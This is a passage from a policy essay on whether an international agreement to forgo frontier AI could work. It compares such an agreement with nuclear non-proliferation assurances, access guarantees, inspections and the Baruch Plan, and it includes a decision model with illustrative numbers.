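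AI also has no record of non-use comparable to that of nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. Whatever explains that record, it makes a promise not to use nuclear weapons somewhat more credible than the text alone would. Armed forces are already buying AI. Patell and Guest note that the US Defense Department has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

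### Promises backed by access and inspections

A state can check its access to an AI system every day, which it can't do with the sincerity of a promise not to attack. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a promise to supply them requires repeated deliveries, and each delivery gives a little evidence about the supplier. MIRI's post on outside states proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and helping poorer members with technical assistance and costs. The nuclear cases give some reason to expect such offers to work better than a bare promise. North Korea's eight-year freeze came with fuel oil, and Ukraine's disarmament came with reactor fuel and debt relief.

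A supplier can also cut off access quickly. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Iran responded by expanding its enrichment. A state that had never built a frontier AI industry could not respond in a comparable way. Forethought's essay suggests ways such a state could give the supplier more to lose from a cut-off, such as hosting AI companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access, investing heavily in those companies, or obtaining the means to disable American data centres. Allowing the last would be a remarkable concession by the United States.

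Governments may also promise more than they can deliver. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* points out that governments restrict the spread of AI for security reasons, and that private companies lead its development. A government that promised access would need those companies to provide it, and to keep providing it after a change of administration.

Inspections would help with some promises more than others. Specialised chips come from few factories, and large clusters of them are expensive, so inspectors could plausibly count the chips and check for forbidden training runs. These checks would support a leading state's promise to stop building more powerful AI. A promise not to use AI against someone would be harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what a government does with systems it is allowed to have. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have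 to be confident that the known systems could not or would not threaten it and that no secret ones existed, and both would be very difficult to verify.

On this evidence, a bare promise not to use AI against a state would probably carry less weight than the same promise about nuclear weapons. A promise tied to AI access could carry more, but much of the added weight would come from the access.

### The decision model with income and shared benefits

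The earlier model of a nuclear decision can be extended to show how these considerations interact. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. A state forgoes frontier AI when

r × p × (1 − q × d) × L + B < C + S

where

- B is the gain from building frontier AI, beyond what the state could earn by using other countries' systems
- S is the value of the benefits that other states share with it only if it forgoes building.

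The other variables mean the same as before, except that frontier AI replaces the bomb. The cost of the programme, C, is still 5, and the chance of a severe attack, p, is 10%. The state believes there is a 50% chance that the promise will be kept (q = 0.5), and keeping it would halve the threat.

| Case | Value of building without the promise | Value with the promise | Shared benefits needed without the promise | Shared benefits needed with the promise |
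|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income from building (B = 0) | 6 | 4.5 | More than 1 | None |
| Some income (B = 4) | 10 | 8.5 | More than 5 | More than 3.5 |
| High income (B = 10) | 16 | 14.5 | More than 11 | More than 9.5 |
| Some income, but the state's belief in the promise falls to 20% | 10 | 9.4 | More than 5 | More than 4.4 |

When B is 0, as in the nuclear example, the promise is enough by itself. When B is 4, building is still worth 8.5 with the promise, against a cost of 5, so S must exceed 3.5. The promise is still worth 1.5 to the state, but it replaces only part of the payment the state would otherwise require, and that part shrinks as AI offers more income.

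The shared benefits are themselves a promise. If the state thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving them, the offer has to be worth more than 7 rather than 3.5. Benefits that every country receives do not count towards S, so Britain's offer of expertise would not change this calculation.

The table assumes that a state which tries to build frontier AI succeeds. If it instead has only a 10% chance of success and pays the full cost either way, then with B at 4 and no promise, the attempt is worth 1. That is far below the cost of 5, so the state won't try, even without an inducement not to. If nobody shares benefits, the promise changes the decision only for states whose chance of success is between 50% and about 59%, and few states are likely to be in that range.

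Penalties could replace some of the shared benefits. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from states outside the treaty and deny them chips. If such measures raised C to 9, a state with B at 4 would forgo AI if it had the promise, even if it received no benefits, and would build AI if it did not have the promise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies more on threats, with rival powers deterring each other by the prospect of sabotage. But as Pauly argues, a threat works only if the target expects to be left alone when it complies.

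MIRI cites Iran, whose nuclear programme other governments repeatedly sabotaged, as an example of how to deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology. The example could easily discourage states from joining an AI agreement, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was still in the NPT and not known to be building a weapon.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

The NPT may be the wrong precedent for an AI agreement. When it opened for signature, five states already had nuclear weapons and the others knew what they were giving up. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so an agreement now would be closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy made when only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union rejected that plan as an unfair attempt to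 preserve American dominance. China could see an American proposal to halt AI in the same way. The Baruch Plan is only one case, but its failure suggests that the NPT's wide membership is a poor guide to what states would accept before superintelligence exists.

The same review reports the criticism that a "club" of advanced states may deepen the inequality between its members and everyone else. This criticism applies to both technologies. India raised a similar objection to the NPT, and a better security promise would not have answered it. Some scholars doubt that holding back is the safer course. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of human-level AI could increase strategic stability.

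A deeper objection is that the motive for restraint may differ. A bomb endangers mainly the builder's enemies, but if MIRI is right, superintelligence would kill its builder too. A government that believed this would put B below zero. If B were −4 and the other figures stayed the same, building would be worth only 2 even without a promise, and the state would forgo it. Such a government would care less about promises of non-use than about whether its rivals had also stopped. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause.

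For governments in that position, arms-control inspections are a closer precedent than security assurances. Aarne and Petrie modelled a race between two blocs that can either keep an agreement or break it. In their model, a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement if each valued winning only moderately more than the existing balance of power and had at most a 75% chance of winning by breaking the agreement first. Neither side needs a promise that the other will not use AI against it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist, which suggests that most governments still expect to gain from building more powerful AI.
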